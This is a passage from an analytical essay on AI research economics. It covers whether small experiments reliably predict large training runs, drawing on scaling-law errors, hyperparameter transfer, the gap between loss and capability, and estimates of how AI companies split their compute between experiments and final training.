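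Epoch AI quotes early measurements of the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, which were 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. The gain therefore grew 4.1-fold while compute grew 30-fold, which implies an exponent of log(4.1)/log(30) = 0.417. From 3 × 10¹⁶ to 10²³, compute grows by another factor of 3.3 million. The predicted gain is

26 × (3.3 million)^0.417 ≈ 13,600.

If the second measurement had been 20 instead of 26, the exponent would have been 0.34 and the prediction about 3,300. An error of less than a quarter in a small experiment changes the prediction fourfold. Researchers can reduce this problem by using more runs and extrapolating over a shorter range. For example, before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute.

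A fair comparison also needs suitable settings at each size. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In a layer of width n, each unit multiplies n inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. With Adam, a standard optimiser, one step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the width. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the total change is roughly proportional to the learning rate times n. Doubling the width therefore doubles the effect of each step, unless the researcher halves the learning rate.

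By this rule, if the best learning rate at a width of 256 is 0.004, the best rate at a width of 8,192 should be about 0.004/32 = 0.000125. Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI worked out such rules for the different parts of a network. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7% as much compute as training the larger model.

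This technique, called hyperparameter transfer, replaces large experiments with theory, much as local mode analysis did for multigrid. Without it, a researcher might reject a good idea that failed in a large model only because the learning rate was wrong. Gundlach and colleagues used a more empirical version, tuning the learning rate at several sizes and fitting a smooth curve through the results.

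### When small runs mislead

The best-known failure of a scaling law concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded from small runs that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Under their rule, a thousandfold increase in compute called for a model about 155 times larger but only 6.5 times more text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that both should grow about 32-fold, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Barnett estimates that their experiments took about 10²³ operations.

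Larger experiments exposed the mistake, but it came partly from how the researchers had set up and analysed the small ones. Kaplan's team didn't count the parameters in the embedding, the table that turns each word into numbers. An embedding with 50,000 entries and a width of 256 has 12.8 million parameters, about 80% of the total in a four-layer model, but the embedding makes up less than 1% of a model the size of GPT-3. Leaving it out therefore distorted the trend at small sizes. The team also used the same warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises from a low value, for short and long runs. A more careful analysis could have corrected both problems without a large run.

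More recent work has found other ways for small runs to mislead:

- Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI.
- Forethought cites a study called *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but can hurt when it is plentiful.
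- Johan Bjorck and colleagues showed in 2025 that longer training runs need a lower learning rate. Someone who adjusts only for the width of the model, and then trains it for much longer, will use a rate that is too high. The best rate falls in a regular way, however, so researchers can correct for this too.

Predicting the loss correctly may not be enough, because companies care about what a model can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning after pretraining made much of the difference. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

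Loss can also improve much faster than capabilities. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital reports no comparable acceleration in measures of capability. A small experiment that accurately predicts pretraining loss may therefore leave researchers uncertain about the finished model's capabilities.

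### What companies spend on experiments

AI companies use less than half of their research compute for the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimated this share for OpenAI and two Chinese companies.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs | Other compute per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
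| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The remainder includes more than small tests of new ideas. For OpenAI, it includes "derisking runs", which prepare for a final training run and may be large, because Epoch AI excluded them from its estimate for final training. It may also include unreleased models and the generation of training data.

These estimates cast further doubt on Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version of the bottleneck, which assumed that research compute was a third of training compute. If training means only final runs, OpenAI's other research compute was about nine times its training compute. The press report behind their assumption may have counted many experimental runs as training. Using a different constant ratio would not change their estimate of the elasticity, but the estimate would change if the companies' ratios changed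 over time, as they may have.

OpenAI's budget was also very large compared with the cost of the experiments in Barnett's catalogue. If a chip costs $2 an hour and sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, repeating the Transformer experiments would cost about $75, and repeating those on multi-token prediction would cost about $710,000. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute other than final runs could have paid for more than 6,000 projects the size of the multi-token prediction one. The company must therefore have tested far more ideas than outsiders know about, run much larger experiments, or spent much of the money on other things. OpenAI evidently found this compute worth buying, but its spending doesn't show how much slower its research would have been with half as much.

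In December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That figure includes the compute used after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

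Kaplan's statement is evidence against the idea that capabilities improve only when training runs grow a great deal, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have found its improvements with little experiment compute. At the same $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $185 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that $10 billion went to serving customers, but the rest could have paid for experiments that used far more compute than training the released models did.

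Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate compute, which could show how much goes to experiments. To learn how large the experiments need to be, outsiders would also have to know how often small tests correctly predicted which ideas would work in a large model.
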